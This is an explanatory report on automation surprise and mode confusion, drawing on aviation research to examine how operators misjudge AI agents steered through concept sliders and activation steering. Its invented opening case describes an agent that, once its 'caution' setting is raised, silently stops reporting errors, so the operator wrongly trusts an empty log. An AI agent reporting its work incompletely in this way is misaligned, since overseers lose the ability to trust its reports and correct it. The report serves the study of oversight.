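# Automation surprise when operators steer AI agents through internal concept controls

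## What automation surprise is, and what it means to steer an agent by its internal concepts

An automation surprise is an event in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect. The term developed in research on airline cockpits, but it also applies to a newer way of controlling AI systems, in which an operator uses a slider or editable field to change a concept inside the model rather than the instructions the model reads. Suppose an operator runs a software agent, an AI system that works through a long programming job by itself, and the interface has a slider labelled "caution". After the agent carelessly deletes something, the operator raises the slider from 0 to 3. The agent now edits fewer files and deletes nothing, but it also stops reporting errors. The operator assumed that a more cautious agent would report more errors, so they conclude from the empty error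 log that the job is going well.

In this invented case, the operator makes two separate mistakes. The operator has a false belief about what the agent is now set to do, and is more confident in it than an empty log justifies.

### Modes, and how people lose track of them

A system surprises people when it behaves differently from what they expected. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby represented the system's behaviour and the operator's mental model (their understanding of how the system behaves) as two diagrams of states and transitions. A program then searched for sequences of events after which the diagrams no longer matched, since each mismatch is a potential surprise.

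Many such disagreements concern modes. A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote that controls a television, a stereo, a cable box and a VCR. Someone presses the "VCR" button, starts a film, gets a phone call and presses "mute". Nothing happens, because the remote is still in VCR mode, where "mute" has no function. Pressing "mute" was a mode error, an action that suits a mode other than the active one. It resulted from mode confusion, here the mistaken belief that the remote was controlling the television. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, stress that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the active mode and a device that responds differently to the same action in different modes.

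The person with the remote lacked mode awareness, which is knowledge of the system's current mode and of what it will do next. This awareness is harder to keep when the system changes mode by itself. On a rainy night, Degani set a car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour, then pressed the gas pedal to keep up with faster traffic and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the exit ramp, Degani had forgotten about the cruise control and released the pedal to slow down. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car lurched into an empty intersection. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, call this an indirect mode change, one that the automation makes without an explicit command from the operator.

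Andre and Degani worked through the car's possible states and found that its controls looked the same whether the driver had merely switched the cruise control on or had set a speed and then overridden it with the pedal. A driver who knew the design perfectly but didn't remember the last ten miles could not have told from the controls what would happen next. Forgetfulness alone therefore doesn't explain the incident, because a control can be visible without showing which state the system is in.

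Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded from their work with pilots that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. All three conditions apply to the agent with the caution slider.

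### Trust and reliance

An operator can understand a system accurately and still trust it too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude of expecting an agent to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. For example, a cook has calibrated trust in a kitchen scale if she uses it to weigh flour but not half a gram of yeast.

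Reliance is behaviour, and overreliance means following a system when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. Too much trust often leads to overreliance, but a person may also have to rely on a system they distrust (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*).

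### What a concept control changes

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. Activations vary with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training that stay the same between inputs.

To say that a model represents a concept is to say that some pattern in the activations goes along with the concept across many different inputs. The claim is stronger if changing the pattern also changes the output in the way the concept would suggest. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. (The finding is about patterns of numbers. Whether the model feels anything is another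 matter.)

An internal concept control lets a person change such a representation, and there are two main families. One overwrites a named concept. This requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from them. A bird classifier of this kind might estimate wing colour and beak shape before it predicts a species. If it mistakes a black wing for a brown one, the user can correct the wing colour, and the model recomputes the species. Researchers call this correction a concept intervention.

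The other family, activation steering, needs no special structure. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as controlling a language model's behaviour by adding a direction to the hidden activations while the model runs. The direction is the steering vector, and the steering coefficient sets its strength and sign. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), early methods took the difference between a model's activations on two opposing prompts, and a later one averaged such differences over many examples to get a steadier direction. Developers can now automate much of this. The method in *Persona vectors*, which covers traits such as sycophancy, politeness and humour, needs only a definition of a trait to find its direction, so a developer who wanted a caution slider could start from a sentence defining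 caution.

Correcting the wing colour changes one entry in a list that the user can read, and the answer depends on that list. A steering vector instead shifts activations that all the later layers use for whatever purpose, so the slider's label names the intended effect but may not cover everything that changes.

Prompting differs from steering because a prompt is text, which the model processes along with the rest of its input. The operator can reread it, show it to a colleague, or notice that a later instruction contradicts it, whereas a steering vector leaves no words in the transcript. Steering and prompting also differ in what they do well. In the tests in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting at bringing out personality traits, but did much worse at imitating public figures, where the model has to get facts right. The steered text scored 49.3 for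 coherence, against about 88 under prompting, and steered models often lost track of the user's request. Results vary by steering method. A newer method from Xenos and colleagues kept pace with a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) over several turns, while other steering methods drifted. It remains unclear why steering works at all, according to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025).

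A slider setting counts as a mode under the definition above, since the agent responds to the same request in one way at 0 and in another at 3. But the remote control's designers knew what each button does in each of its four modes, whereas the slider has a continuous range and nobody has written down what the agent does at 3. Rushby's method checks the operator's beliefs against a diagram of the system's states, and no such diagram exists for a steered language model.

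*DimSteer* (2026), an interface for writing with a language model, acknowledges this uncertainty. The system generates several continuations of a prompt, finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and offers those directions to the writer as controls. The paper calls each control an "interface hypothesis", meaning that it is approximate, tied to the current prompt, and open to the user's interpretation. The label "caution" on a slider is also a hypothesis about what the slider does, though it does not look like one. The operator in the invented case correctly remembers that the slider is set to 3 but is wrong about how that setting affects the agent.

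### Confusion and misplaced confidence

The evidence on such controls therefore has to show both whether operators misjudge what state the system is in (mode confusion) and whether they are surer than the facts allow (misplaced confidence). The caution slider produced both problems at once, but either can occur without the other.

A small study suggests that people can misunderstand a control and still be careful about their conclusions. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers to debug an image classifier. Participants could select a component of the model, such as one that responded to "woman", and move a slider from −1, which removed it, to +1, which doubled it. All eight corrected the classifier's errors in both tasks, but only one understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted the model's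 weights, and another thought it fine-tuned the model (trained it further). Yet five participants pointed out limits to their own conclusions without being asked, and four of those five had misread the slider. One wondered whether the concepts were really independent of each other.

Misreading how a control works differs slightly from mode confusion, which is a mistake about the system's current state, but it can easily lead to it. For example, someone who believes that a slider retrains the model may expect the change to persist after the slider returns to zero. With eight people and two fairly obvious faults to find, the study cannot show how common such misreadings are. It shows only that the same person can misunderstand the control and still hedge their conclusion.

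The lawyers with the invented citations trusted false output, but no hidden setting misled them, so their misplaced confidence didn't come from confusion about modes. An operator using a slider can make the same kind of mistake. The operator might know that a setting of 3 silences the error reports and read the raw logs instead, but then put the agent's code into service untested, assuming that a cautious agent writes safe code. That operator is right about the agent's state but has no good reason to trust its work.

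An operator may leave a faulty agent running because they are wrong about its mode or because they trust its work too much. Counting how often people go along with an AI system doesn't distinguish these causes. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers have used this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the concepts differ. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter would have to stop the operator before the agent's next action and ask what the agent is about to do and how sure the operator is.

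Nobody appears to have run that experiment on people who steer an agent by its internal concepts. Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier works that measured anything about the users of steering. One, with 12 participants, mostly examined whether a tool for exploring concepts was usable. The other asked 190 people to rate the emotion and readability of steered text, so it tested whether readers notice steering rather than whether steering improves their decisions. There is more research on reliance, but 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, whereas the operator of a software agent may well have months of practice with it.

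Most of the available studies concern classifiers, chatbots and game-playing agents, while this report is about agents that do real work over many steps. Labarta's participants moved a slider, reran the classifier and saw the new prediction immediately. An agent may take dozens of steps before a changed concept makes any visible difference, and Sarter and Woods observed that, in automated systems generally, longer delays between an input and its effect make errors harder to detect. They also noted that once a system can act alone for long stretches, the operator's error may be a failure to step in. The operator who raised the caution slider pressed no wrong button afterward, and would have had to notice that reports were missing to catch the problem.

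## How pilots lose track of what their automation is doing

Researchers have studied mode confusion in airline pilots since the 1980s. In a modern airliner, a flight management system can fly almost the whole route. Pilots give it targets, such as an altitude or a speed, and choose the mode it uses to reach them. They can set single targets with knobs and buttons on a panel, or type a whole flight path into a keyboard unit that displays the data across many pages. Short labels on one of the main displays show which modes are active. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways to change altitude in such a cockpit.

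### How a surprise develops

In February 1990 an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods trace the accident partly to a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the aircraft descends as steeply as it must to keep its speed, and altitude limits that the crew programmed earlier no longer apply. A pilot can choose open descent by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. But the mode also comes on without a pull if the pilot selects a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target, as happened at Bangalore, because the system has by then entered a phase for capturing that target.

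The trouble began when the pilot entered a lower altitude, an ordinary input that also changed the mode (an indirect mode change). From then on, the aircraft would not behave as the crew expected. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know the aircraft was inside the 200-foot band and so didn't expect the mode to change.

Mode labels don't always keep pilots aware of what the automation is doing, because pilots have other things to watch and have to know that a change is due to check the labels at the right time. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." The labels give only the name of the mode, and *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* argues that crews also need to see the system's current targets, its limits and how to intervene.

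The crew at Bangalore discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Late discovery is typical, according to Woods and Sarter, who drew on simulator studies and incident reports up to 1997. Crews generally notice the problem when the aircraft flies through an altitude where it should have levelled off or passes the point where it should have started down, rather than from the displays. The time left to recover therefore depends on how soon the wrong mode has a visible effect.

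Most surprises end harmlessly. In one case that a pilot described to Sarter and Woods, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew hadn't changed the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the displayed start of the descent, the aircraft did not descend. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why and started the descent themselves. The computer then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The computer had still been using the old cruise altitude, which the crew had forgotten about, and no mode had changed without their knowledge.

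### What pilots knew about a system they used every day

That story comes from a survey of pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Sarter and Woods sent out 887 questionnaires and got 135 back. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. These percentages may well be too high, because 85% of the pilots didn't reply and those with a problem to report had more reason to.

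Pilots sent in 54 reports about entering data, 38 about how the system calculates a descent, and 28 about mode changes they had not commanded. Most of the mode-change reports involved vertical speed mode, in which the aircraft climbs or descends at a rate the pilot has chosen. If that rate pushes the airspeed out of its target range, the system switches to another mode to protect the aircraft, and the rate of climb or descent can change sharply without any action by the crew.

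Sarter and Woods then built these problems into a simulator experiment with 20 pilots. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six had almost finished their training for it. Each pilot flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did. The researchers asked questions during quiet moments.

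Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. The pilots as a group did much worse on tasks that required knowing what a mode does or when it changes.

| Probe | Full answer | Pilots who fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | Disconnect the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust | 16 of 20 |
| Predict the mode labels during the takeoff run | Both of the main labels | 15 of 20 |
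| Say when the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | Below 2,000 feet | 15 of 20 |
| Leave approach mode after the aircraft has locked onto the landing path | All three methods that work | 17 of 20 |
| Explain how the system holds its speed in two types of programmed descent | The right control method for each | 11 and 12 of 20 |
| Say where each of those descents ends | The right point for each | 8 and 11 of 20 |
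| Explain what follows if the radio signal for the descent path fails | The effects above and below 1,500 feet | 46% and 85% |

Some of these failures matter more than others. A pilot can land safely for years without knowing the exact altitude at which a mode becomes available. Of the 17 pilots who fell short on approach mode, three still knew two of the three ways out of it, but seven knew none, and another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked. If air traffic control had ordered an immediate turn to avoid a collision, this last group would have lost time trying methods that failed.

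The abandoned takeoff is the most worrying case. Below 64 knots the autothrottle drives the thrust levers forward to takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again while the aircraft is braking. Sixteen pilots described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected. Of the four who disconnected it, one did so only because it seemed to be standard procedure.

When the radio signal failed during the final descent, its indicator and the guidance bars vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The missing error reports in the caution-slider example would be just as easy to overlook.

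The pilots with line experience did clearly better than the trainees on only three tasks. They were also less likely to enter a new target and forget to switch on a mode that would pursue it (two of the 14, compared with five of the six trainees). So they had learned to operate the system, but on most probes they understood it little better than the trainees.

Many of the pilots had not known about these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterward. Sarter and Woods saw some sign of overconfidence, since the simulator revealed more problems, and more serious ones, than pilots' survey answers suggested. The evidence would be stronger if they had asked each pilot to predict their own performance and compared the prediction with the result. They offer the plausible explanation that pilots can get by with a few familiar methods, so they rarely meet a situation that exposes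 what they don't know, and when they do, the displays give them little to learn from.

### Why flight hours did not help

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe found no sign that pilots fill these gaps as they gain experience. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew, and could use the answers of 178. These pilots had between 205 and 20,500 hours of flying experience. Each received three of five scenarios.

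The easiest scenario involved an aircraft that overshoots a radio course because air traffic control ordered too sharp a turn. A pilot flying by hand would have the same problem, and 83% of the pilots gave only correct explanations. In another scenario, the crew selects a lower altitude just as a climbing aircraft starts to capture its target, much as at Bangalore. This time the aircraft doesn't respond to the new altitude and continues to climb. Only 49% of the pilots gave only correct explanations for this, and 21% did for a programmed descent that misses an altitude restriction because of calculations the crew can't see.

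Rank, years of flying, flight hours and experience with automation did not predict how well a pilot did, though there was a weak trend for pilots with more automation experience to do worse. But pilots who regarded the flight management system as more predictable gave better explanations, and on the programmed descent, those who thought it both more predictable and more complex gave better answers.

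Understanding a system probably makes it look predictable, rather than the other way round, but a questionnaire can't settle the direction, so the result doesn't justify telling pilots that the system is predictable. Explaining a surprise on paper is also different from handling one in the air. Still, the result fits the simulator experiment, where experience helped mostly with operating the system. Only eight pilots in the questionnaire study said they knew little about automation, so here too, many seem to have felt more familiar with the system than their explanations justified.

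This suggests that an operator who steers an agent with a concept slider for months might learn which settings usually work without learning what the settings do, though nobody has tested this.

### One action, two results

Better training could correct a pilot's false beliefs about the system, but it wouldn't have helped with the cruise control that surprised Degani on the exit ramp. Andre and Degani showed why by drawing the cruise control as a five-level state machine, a diagram of states and transitions like the ones Rushby compared.

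| Level | State of the cruise control | What controls the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | The driver |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | The driver |
| 3 | On, with a speed in memory, after the driver has braked | The driver, until they press "resume" |
| 4 | Engaged, while the driver presses the gas pedal | The driver, for as long as the car is faster than the set speed |
| 5 | Active | The cruise control |

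Setting the speed takes Degani's car from level 2 straight to level 5, and pressing the gas pedal then moves it to level 4. Once the driver releases the pedal and the car slows to the set speed, it returns to level 5 automatically. This is the only transition in the diagram that isn't triggered by a button or pedal.

If a driver takes their foot off the pedal at level 2, the car keeps slowing. At level 4, it slows to the set speed and the cruise control takes over. The driver can't distinguish the two levels by looking at the switches, and Degani's car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged, so the same action could have either result.

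Engineers call this non-determinism, although the machine does the same thing every time at level 4 and is unpredictable only to the driver.

Andre and Degani set a strict standard, requiring that people be able to tell the state from the display without relying on memory. A design that depends on drivers remembering that they set the cruise control will sometimes fail, because cruise control is meant to let them stop thinking about it.

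Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, add the operator's mental model, as Rushby did, and compare it with how the machine works and what its interface shows. Unlike the other two, the operator's understanding keeps changing, as people forget things or hear a new explanation from a colleague. Together the two papers yield a test for mode problems that anyone can apply to other controls:

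1. Draw the machine's states and every event that moves it from one state to another, including events that the operator does not cause.
2. For each state, write down everything the operator can see, hear or feel.
3. Draw a second diagram of what the operator believes the states are and what each action does in them.
4. Look for states in the first diagram that the operator cannot tell apart. If the same action, or no action at all, leads to different results in two of them, the control has a mode problem even for an operator who understands it perfectly.
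5. Compare the two diagrams. Where they predict different results for the same action, the operator has a false belief. Check whether the display would correct it before the machine's behaviour does.

The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, has problems at the last two steps in the analysis by Barshi and colleagues. On the previous 737 model, an electric motor tilts a large surface on the tail to push the nose up or down. If the motor runs the wrong way, the pilot can stop it by moving the control column in the opposite direction, which triggers a switch under the cockpit floor.

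For the MAX, Boeing added a system called MCAS that pushes the nose down when the aircraft is close to a stall. A pilot may well be pulling the column back then, and this would have stopped the motor, so Boeing disabled the floor switch whenever MCAS was pushing the nose down. Pulling back therefore stopped the motor when the autopilot was driving it but not when MCAS was. No display showed which system was driving the motor, so the pilot couldn't predict what pulling back would do (step 4).

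Pilots who came from the older model would also have expected the column to stop the motor every time (step 5). Barshi and colleagues used the older aircraft's diagram to represent this belief. They note that better displays would have solved only part of the problem, because a column that stops every nose-up movement but only some nose-down ones is confusing in itself. MCAS could also repeat its command after a five-second pause, any number of times, until the forces on the tail were too great for a pilot to overcome by hand. Boeing changed the design after the crashes.

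The analysis identifies what a pilot could not have known from the cockpit, but it doesn't establish what the two crews believed. It uses a diagram of the older aircraft as a stand-in for the beliefs of crews who were flying the new one.

### What the accident record can tell

Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists 26 accidents and incidents between 1972 and 2013 in which automation played a part. Going by the short descriptions, about half involve a mode that the crew had not intended or did not expect. Three involve nearly the same mistake. At Gatwick in 1988, San Diego in 1990 and Strasbourg in 1992, an A320 descended at a set vertical speed when the crew had meant to set a descent angle. At San Diego, the pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, but the crew caught the error. The crash at Strasbourg was fatal.

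Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit of this kind in which pilots enter both values in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. A separate indication shows which one the number stands for. The design therefore technically passes step 4 of the test, because the two states look different to anyone who reads that indication. But a busy crew can still miss necessary information that is on the display.

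The other half of the list has less to do with modes. It includes a jammed throttle at Bucharest and severe icing at Roselawn, Indiana. Many cases would fit several categories. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew accidentally switched on the mode for breaking off a landing, tried to continue the landing, and engaged the autopilot, which then trimmed the nose up while they were pushing it down. The aircraft stalled and crashed. This was a slip, a mode problem and a struggle to control the automation, so any breakdown of such accidents by cause will count some of them more than once. The list also doesn't show how often pilots confuse modes, because it leaves out the flights on which they noticed the mistake in time.

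Estimates of how common the problem is depend heavily on what people report. Gawron quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration team that found a lack of mode awareness in 6% of the reports it examined and incorrect settings in 28%. These categories overlap, because a pilot who is wrong about the mode may well enter the wrong setting. The team suspected the 6% was too low, since pilots can hardly report something they were not aware of.

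Gawron reproduces a second count, by Funk, Lyall and Riley, of how often the literature, incident reports and experts mentioned various problems with automation. Excessive confidence in automation accounted for 7% of the mentions, automation whose state is hidden for 6%, and errors in selecting a mode for 1%. The problems mentioned most often may not be the ones that occur most often, but the figures suggest that aviation specialists worried about excessive confidence at least as much as about mode errors.

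### Is mode confusion only a label?

An investigator who knows which mode was active and how the flight ended can easily say that the crew was confused about the mode. The term may then add nothing to the fact that the aircraft did something the crew didn't want. Woods and Sarter describe how reviewers who know the outcome similarly ask how anyone could have missed the critical information, although it didn't stand out at the time. Even researchers who use these terms doubt them. Andre and Degani call "automation surprises" an ill-defined phrase, and Sarter and Woods concede that situation awareness, the broader concept that includes mode awareness, is "just a label" for a variety of mental activities.

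Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, distinguishes two ways of explaining these events. One compares an individual's thinking with a norm, while the other looks at how people and equipment together make sense of a situation. Someone who prefers the second could say that "lost mode awareness" only names the difference between what the crew knew during the flight and what the investigator knows now.

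The same problem occurs in research on automated driving. Plum and Shi (2025) point out in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that experimenters often infer what drivers understand from how they behave. But a driver who takes the wheel too late may have been wrong about the mode, or may have known the mode and reacted slowly. If the late reaction is the only evidence that the driver was confused, it is circular to explain the reaction by the confusion.

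Researchers can look for mode problems before anything goes wrong, which is the best reply to the objection about hindsight. The five-step test requires only a design and an account of what its users believe, and Barshi and colleagues describe non-determinism as a general property that analysts can look for in any system. The simulator experiment didn't depend on hindsight either. Sarter and Woods knew the right way to abandon the takeoff before they asked any pilots about it, and 16 of 20 pilots left out the autothrottle.

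This answers the objection that mode confusion is only a label. Applying the label to a particular crew after a crash still requires evidence of what that crew believed. The five-step test also can't predict how many people a flawed design will confuse.

Finding out what people believe is difficult even in a laboratory, because asking them can change what they believe. Some researchers stop the simulator, blank the displays and ask pilots what is going on. Sarter and Woods object that such questions tell pilots what to think about. In their own experiment, three of the 16 pilots who had forgotten the autothrottle realised their mistake as soon as someone asked about it. They recommend building events into the scenario that a pilot who knows which mode is active will handle differently from one who doesn't, and asking pilots for their reasons afterward.

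An experiment on concept sliders would need the same precaution, because asking an operator whether the agent will still report errors at the new setting might prompt them to check.

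## How a concept control changes a model's behaviour

A steered language model has no state diagram to check, but the calculation a concept control performs when someone moves it is short enough to write out. In a concept bottleneck model, that calculation can be followed through to the answer. With a steering vector, it stops partway through the model, so the only way to find out how the answer changes is to run the model.

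### Correcting a concept

In a concept bottleneck model, a function g turns the input x into a list of concept values c, each between 0 and 1, and a function f computes the answer y from that list alone:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

A concept intervention changes the list of concept values to c′, and the answer becomes y′ = f(c′). The model doesn't run g again, so the other values stay as they were, including any wrong ones.

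Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a model of this kind to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. Its second part is a logistic regression, which multiplies each concept value by a weight, adds up the results to get a number z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The real model has six concepts. A version with three of them and invented weights might compute the probability of a Savannah sparrow from

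z = 3 × (striped chest) + 1 × (white throat) − 2 × (warm-coloured eyebrow) − 1

Suppose the photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, but g misses the stripes on its chest.

| Concept values | Striped chest | White throat | Warm-coloured eyebrow | z | Probability of Savannah | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model predicted them | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 45% | Le Conte's |
| After the user corrects the chest | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 92% | Savannah |
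| If the user corrects only the throat | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 48% | Le Conte's |

Anyone who has the weights can work out the effect of every correction in advance, but people using the model may not have them. Bogani and colleagues tested an interface that shows each concept as a box, blue if the model detected it and grey if it didn't. The colours don't show that stripes count three times as much as a white throat.

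The calculation is harder to follow when f is more complicated than a weighted sum, because the effect of one concept then depends on the others. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested corrections on a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped versions with a non-linear f more than a version with a linear f, although the versions had been about equally accurate beforehand. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy how much corrections will help, and has to test that separately.

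### Adding a steering vector

Activation steering is a single addition, made at one layer or several:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for one token (a word or part of a word), v is the steering vector, usually scaled to length 1, and α is the steering coefficient. A real h has thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If h = (2, 1, 2), v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the operator sets α to 5, the control adds αv = (3, 0, 4) to h, and the activations become (5, 1, 6). The later layers use these new activations, and the control usually adds the same (3, 0, 4) for every token the model writes.

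The formula doesn't describe the text the model produces. Increasing α can change both the kind and the size of the vector's effect.

The same slider setting can also have different effects in different systems. *DimSteer* has sliders that run from −1.5 to +1.5, and it multiplies the coefficient by the length of h, so the added vector grows with the activations. In the example above, h has length 3, so a setting of 1.5 would add 4.5v, three times as much as the plain formula would. Even under the same rule, the usable range varies from model to model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, scaled their coefficients this way for three models and still needed values ten times smaller for one of them. An operator who has learned what a setting of 3 does on one model shouldn't expect it to have the same effect on another.

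### Where the direction comes from

Developers have several ways to find v, and each leaves something different behind the label on the slider.

The most common way to find a concept's direction is to contrast prompts. To get a direction for empathy, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used one language model to write five pairs of instructions and 40 situations, such as a friend who has just lost a job. In each pair, one instruction asked for compassion and the other for detachment. The model they wanted to measure answered every situation under every instruction, giving 400 answers. They discarded answers that didn't show the intended trait, then calculated the mean difference, which is the average of the activations over the compassionate answers minus the average over the detached ones.

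The mean difference also captures anything else that differs between the two sets of texts. Xenos and colleagues showed this by drawing about 90% of their examples from a single topic. A vector computed from simple averages then pointed largely toward the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction), and its steering score fell by 46%. The score for their own method, which filters out directions that vary across many concepts, fell by only 12%.

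A developer can also get a direction from a linear probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept by giving each activation a weight. The weights form the direction, which the developer can add to the activations.

Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples. An encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature values a, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

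a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The W's and b's are numbers learned in training, and σ sets weak values to zero. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back into the activations. To steer the model, a developer adds the decoder direction to the activations or fixes the feature at a high value before decoding. However, the feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it most, so the label describes what the encoder detects.

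*DimSteer* instead uses the directions along which the model's own continuations vary most. It averages the activations over each of 30 completions and keeps the top three directions, called principal components. These directions have no names, and which end counts as positive is arbitrary. A second language model therefore reads sample texts from both ends, proposes a label of one or two words and judges which end has more of that quality. If necessary, the system flips the direction so that moving the slider right increases the labelled quality.

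An earlier test of this procedure compared the top two directions with 245 requests people had made for stylistic controls. Nearly 73% of the directions matched a request, but the directions covered only about 44% of the requests. In a separate check, raters judged that the texts at the two ends of a direction fit its label in about 76% of ratings. Two of the writing tasks in the *DimSteer* study each had a slider called "Formality", but the system computed each slider from a separate set of 30 completions, so the two sliders may not have pushed in the same direction.

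### How a display reads a concept

A display can use a direction to measure a concept without changing anything. It projects the activations onto the direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the direction's length:

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

In the example above, the reading before steering is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8. After steering it is 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8, so it has risen by α.

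A raw reading of 2.8 means little to a user. Karny and colleagues take each reading by projecting the activations at the last token of a chatbot's instructions. They then divide it by the highest reading they could get from instructions written to express that trait as strongly as possible. A displayed empathy of 0.3 therefore means 30% of that maximum, not a 30% chance of an empathetic reply.

The researchers checked the readings against instructions to show a trait at one of five levels. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the readings for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination, which is one of the traits that matter most for safety. Shorter instructions produced more extreme readings than longer ones with the same meaning. Because the check compared the readings with the requested levels,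 it doesn't show how well the readings predict what the chatbot goes on to say.

### The best gauge and the best lever

Operators can use a direction to measure a concept or to change it, but the direction that measures a concept best is often poor at changing it.

The best direction for measuring a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose a concept raises one activation by 2 and leaves a second unchanged, while the topic of the text raises or lowers both by the same unpredictable amount. The best measure of the concept is the first activation minus the second, which is the direction (1, −1), because the subtraction cancels the effect of the topic. The best steering direction is (1, 0), because the concept changes only the first activation. Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second activation, which the concept never does.

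Sadeghi and Becker tested this on language models with a family of directions that runs from the best gauge to the mean difference:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how the activations vary among texts that are alike with respect to the concept, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how much that variation counts. In the two-activation example, a very small λ gives (1, −1) and a very large one gives (1, 0). The experiments compared 13 values of λ, plus the mean difference itself, on three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For a fair comparison, the steering strengths were set so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

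In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that best measured the concept differed from the one that best steered the model. For truthfulness, the best measuring direction changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, but a direction between the two steered better than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers measured and steered on the same kind of text.

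An earlier system shows how the two roles meet in an interface. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built TalkTuner, which 19 people later tried out. It shows chatbot users what the model's activations imply about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets them change it. The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on conversations that language models had made up:

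- For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and used the activations at its last token.
- For the control probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's own last message, from which the chatbot goes on to write its answer.

Researchers tested whether a probe could be used to steer the chatbot. They asked it 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and steered it toward opposite values of that attribute. A trial succeeded if another model, GPT-4, correctly matched the answers to the settings that produced them.

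| Attribute | Accuracy as a gauge: reading probe | Accuracy as a gauge: control probe | Success as a lever: reading probe | Success as a lever: control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

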